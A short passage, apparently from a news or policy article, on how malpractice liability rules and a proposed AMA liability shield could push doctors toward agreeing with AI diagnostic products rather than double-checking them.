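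Bernstein's team also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's risk of losing a malpractice case, but none of the rules above gives doctors time to do this.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Depending on the wording, such a shield could make it even safer for doctors to agree with the AI. It would protect a doctor who followed bad advice but not one who rejected good advice, because the AI product wouldn't have caused the harm in the second case.
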